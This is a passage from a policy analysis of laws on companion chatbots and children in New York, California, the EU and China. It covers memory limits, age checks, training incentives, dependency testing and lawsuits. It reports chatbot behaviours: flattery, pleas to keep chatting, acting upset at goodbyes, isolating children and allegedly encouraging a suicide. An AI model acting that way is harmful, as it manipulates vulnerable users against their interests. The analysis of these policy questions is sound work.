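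New York's law has no such exception. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The law doesn't define a session, so if a teenager closes the app at 9 p.m. and reopens it at 7 a.m., that might count as a new session even though only ten hours have passed. The rule could also apply to ordinary health information. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child.

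California's SB 1119 turns persistent memory off for children by default. A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of this bill, also describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours.

A company could keep a small safety record separate from the memory the chatbot uses in conversation. The company might record that a child had mentioned self-harm or had a dangerous allergy, and the system could consult the record only to give a warning or offer help. The KIDS Act's exception would seem to allow this, but New York's law probably would not, because it restricts use of the information for any purpose. New York should add a safety exception.

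Memory may also contribute less to attachment than lawmakers suppose. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, it had much less effect than warmth on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend. The evidence that memory increases flattery is stronger, and so is the case for limiting it to protect children's privacy. A law could address both concerns by limiting what a chatbot remembers about children's feelings and opinions while letting it remember facts that keep them safe.

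### Age limits and parental controls

The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from having accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing services. According to *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), the act sets no minimum age for AI companions, but parents would have to enable and control access for children under 13.

Galissaire doubts that parents can handle this responsibility, because many do not know how their children use AI. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 said they used a general-purpose AI tool at least weekly, but only 26% of parents of children that age thought their child did. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most companion services exclude children under 13. Only 32% of the parents surveyed felt they had enough support to help their children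 with AI.

Most of the twelve state laws protect minors only if the company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. SB 1119 requires companies to determine every user's age or apply the protections to everyone. Phones and computers will send apps the age bracket the user entered when setting up the device. On the web, companies will probably need other methods, such as checking identity documents or estimating age from a face. New York also requires an age check before an adult can use the restricted features, and a user's claim to be an adult is not enough.

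These checks reduce privacy for adults, who may have to prove their age before a chatbot can discuss personal matters. However, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either doesn't use a government document or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. It also requires them to delete the information after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

### Training

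Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the warm and agreeable behaviour the article tries to control. A company could keep training its chatbot to earn hearts or return visits from users, then add instructions telling it to be less friendly to children. But Kirk and colleagues found that users can partly undo written instructions by asking a chatbot to behave differently, so the added instructions might not work for long.

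New York allows its attorney general to seek the destruction of algorithms that a company trained on unlawfully obtained data. This penalizes the misuse of data but does not set rules for how companies train models.

There is still a good case for regulating how chatbots behave before regulating how they are trained. Inspectors can observe what a chatbot says, and high enough fines for bad behaviour give the company a reason to fix the training that causes it. Thumbs-up ratings also help developers identify useful answers, so a ban on training with them would discard useful information. Regulators could instead require companies to disclose which user reactions affect the reward used in training, and to test the model for flattery and for pleas to keep chatting before and after each major round of training.

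### When attachment becomes dependency

Article 5 of the EU AI Act already bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by their age, disability or social or economic situation. But the ban applies only when a practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* welcomed the protection for children, but *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, describes the Act's safeguards as "feeble". If a lonely teenager enjoys a companion and returns every night, a regulator might struggle to prove either distorted behaviour or significant harm.

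Under the KIDS Act, a design would only have to be likely to create dependency to be covered, but it is unclear where dependency begins. A child may find comfort in a companion without being harmed. Roeingh thinks the grey area begins when regular use becomes reliance, for instance when a chatbot acts upset when a child says goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

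A company could test for these behaviours before release. Language models playing children of different ages could hold the equivalent of several months of conversations with the chatbot, in which they mention friends, say goodbye and try to quit. Reviewers would count how often the chatbot discouraged the simulated children from leaving or from seeing other people. Such tests would catch blatant manipulation but could miss subtler causes of attachment. A moderately warm chatbot might pass, even though people became most attached to this kind in the trials by Kirk and colleagues.

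Measuring dependency itself requires real users and enough time for it to develop. A company could randomly give consenting adults either its proposed chatbot or a less warm version, then check after several months whether they saw friends less, felt distressed without the chatbot, or had tried and failed to cut down. Suppose 25% of people with the proposed chatbot and 21% of those with the less warm version showed signs of dependency, about the same gap as Kirk and colleagues found for liking less and wanting more. The company would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

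A large developer could afford such a trial, but the results might not apply to children. Giving children a chatbot that researchers suspected of making them dependent would be hard to justify. Companies would therefore have to collect some of the evidence after release. Article 14 would require them to monitor their systems, but it exempts micro and small enterprises. A business with fewer than 50 employees can run an app that many children use, so the exemption should depend on the number of young users.

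Surveys could help with monitoring if companies interpreted them carefully. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general assistants. Galissaire warns that this is not evidence of addiction. But if the figure rose sharply after an update, a company would have good reason to investigate.

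### Character.AI and the courts

Lawsuits changed one of the best-known companion products before most of these laws existed. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed a close attachment to one of its characters. Other families brought similar cases. In October 2025, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

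In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms. Because the settlements avoided trials, they did not establish whether a companion's design caused anyone's death.

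Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The assets it could sell included its users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of these conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

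In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the auction that the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, since the company had also shut out its younger users and faced competition from general assistants.

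The most visible effect of the lawsuits was that the company banned minors from using the product. Excluding minors limits a company's liability without requiring it to make the chatbot act less attached to adults or flatter them less. The law firm CMS cites the company's ban as a precedent for concerns that teenagers will find ways around such restrictions.

Makers of general assistants could also be held liable. Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued the company under consumer protection law in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can also sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

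Lawsuits can address harms that lawmakers didn't foresee, and they give companies a financial reason to prevent those harms. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt.

### The critics and the replies

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is ITIF's more recent case against many of these measures. Nearly 100 chatbot bills are in state legislatures, and Ambrose warns of a patchwork of state laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose urges lawmakers to avoid moral panic, the "addiction" narrative and scapegoating sycophancy, and opposes compulsory age checks for everyone and government-imposed time limits.

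Ambrose still accepts that recent suicides and other tragedies show a need for effective rules, and supports crisis safeguards, more research and better parental controls. Ambrose also proposes a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device, which resembles California's age signal but would be optional.

The objection that state laws form a patchwork is stronger for rules about conversation than for rules on disclosure and crisis response, where one design can satisfy most states. California generally requires companies to take reasonable measures and submit to audits, while New York can penalise particular outputs, so a company could follow California's process and still break New York's law.

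Business groups also fear that companies will withdraw useful products. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), The Business Council argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework help.

Events in China suggest that this fear is reasonable. After the new rules took effect, ByteDance's app Doubao turned off its feature for user-built agents, and more than 8 million of them became read-only, according to ZURB's *The Regulators Just Redrew Your Product Map*. The rules exempted productivity agents, but ZURB says platforms could not practically check millions of agents to tell which were companions. Users had until 15 October to export their chats or lose them.

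A ban on companion chatbots could leave people who have nobody else to talk to worse off, unless they are also offered human company. A therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful". This is a stronger argument against sudden bans for adults than against limits on manipulation, because a chatbot can listen kindly without objecting when someone leaves.

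Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the State Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* and said lawmakers must act to prevent more deaths. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, called it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. Supporters have a good case for rules on suicide, secrecy and isolation, where the possible harm is severe and the restrictions take little away from users, but that argument does not justify stopping a chatbot from remembering a user's allergy.

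### Which rules are worth having

The table compares each type of rule under two assumptions: that chatbots are supernormal social stimuli, and that they are not.

| Rule | If they are | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little effect on people who already know | Protects people from deception |
| Crisis response | Does not reduce the exaggeration | Could save lives |
| Limits on simulated feeling | Reduces one of the main signals | May remove harmless comfort and role-play |
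| Limits on flattery | Reduces exaggerated agreement | Prevents bad advice |
| Limits on memory | May reduce attention and flattery | Protects privacy but can impair safety |
| Limits on appeals to stay | Slightly reduces displays of attachment | Makes it easier to leave |
| Age limits | Reduces children's exposure | May cut them off from useful help |

Limits on flattery and manipulative appeals are the best choices, because they would help whether or not the comparison with animals holds. Crisis response is also worth requiring for the same reason. The case for broad limits on simulated feeling depends much more on the comparison, so governments should first apply them to children and measure the results.

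These rules mostly do not restrict constant availability and instant replies, the two signals on which chatbots most obviously exceed people. A chatbot could obey New York's law and still answer a teenager within seconds at 3 a.m. Parents can sometimes limit the hours of use, and a federal bill that Ambrose discusses would give them more control, but nobody has shown that such limits reduce dependency.

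New York's law takes effect six months before most of California's new duties. Researchers could use those six months to compare teenagers in New York with similar teenagers elsewhere, measuring their time with chatbots, contact with friends and use of crisis services. The comparison would work only if companies changed their chatbots in New York alone and gave researchers access to the data. Lawmakers could require that access now, before companies settle on a single version for the whole country.
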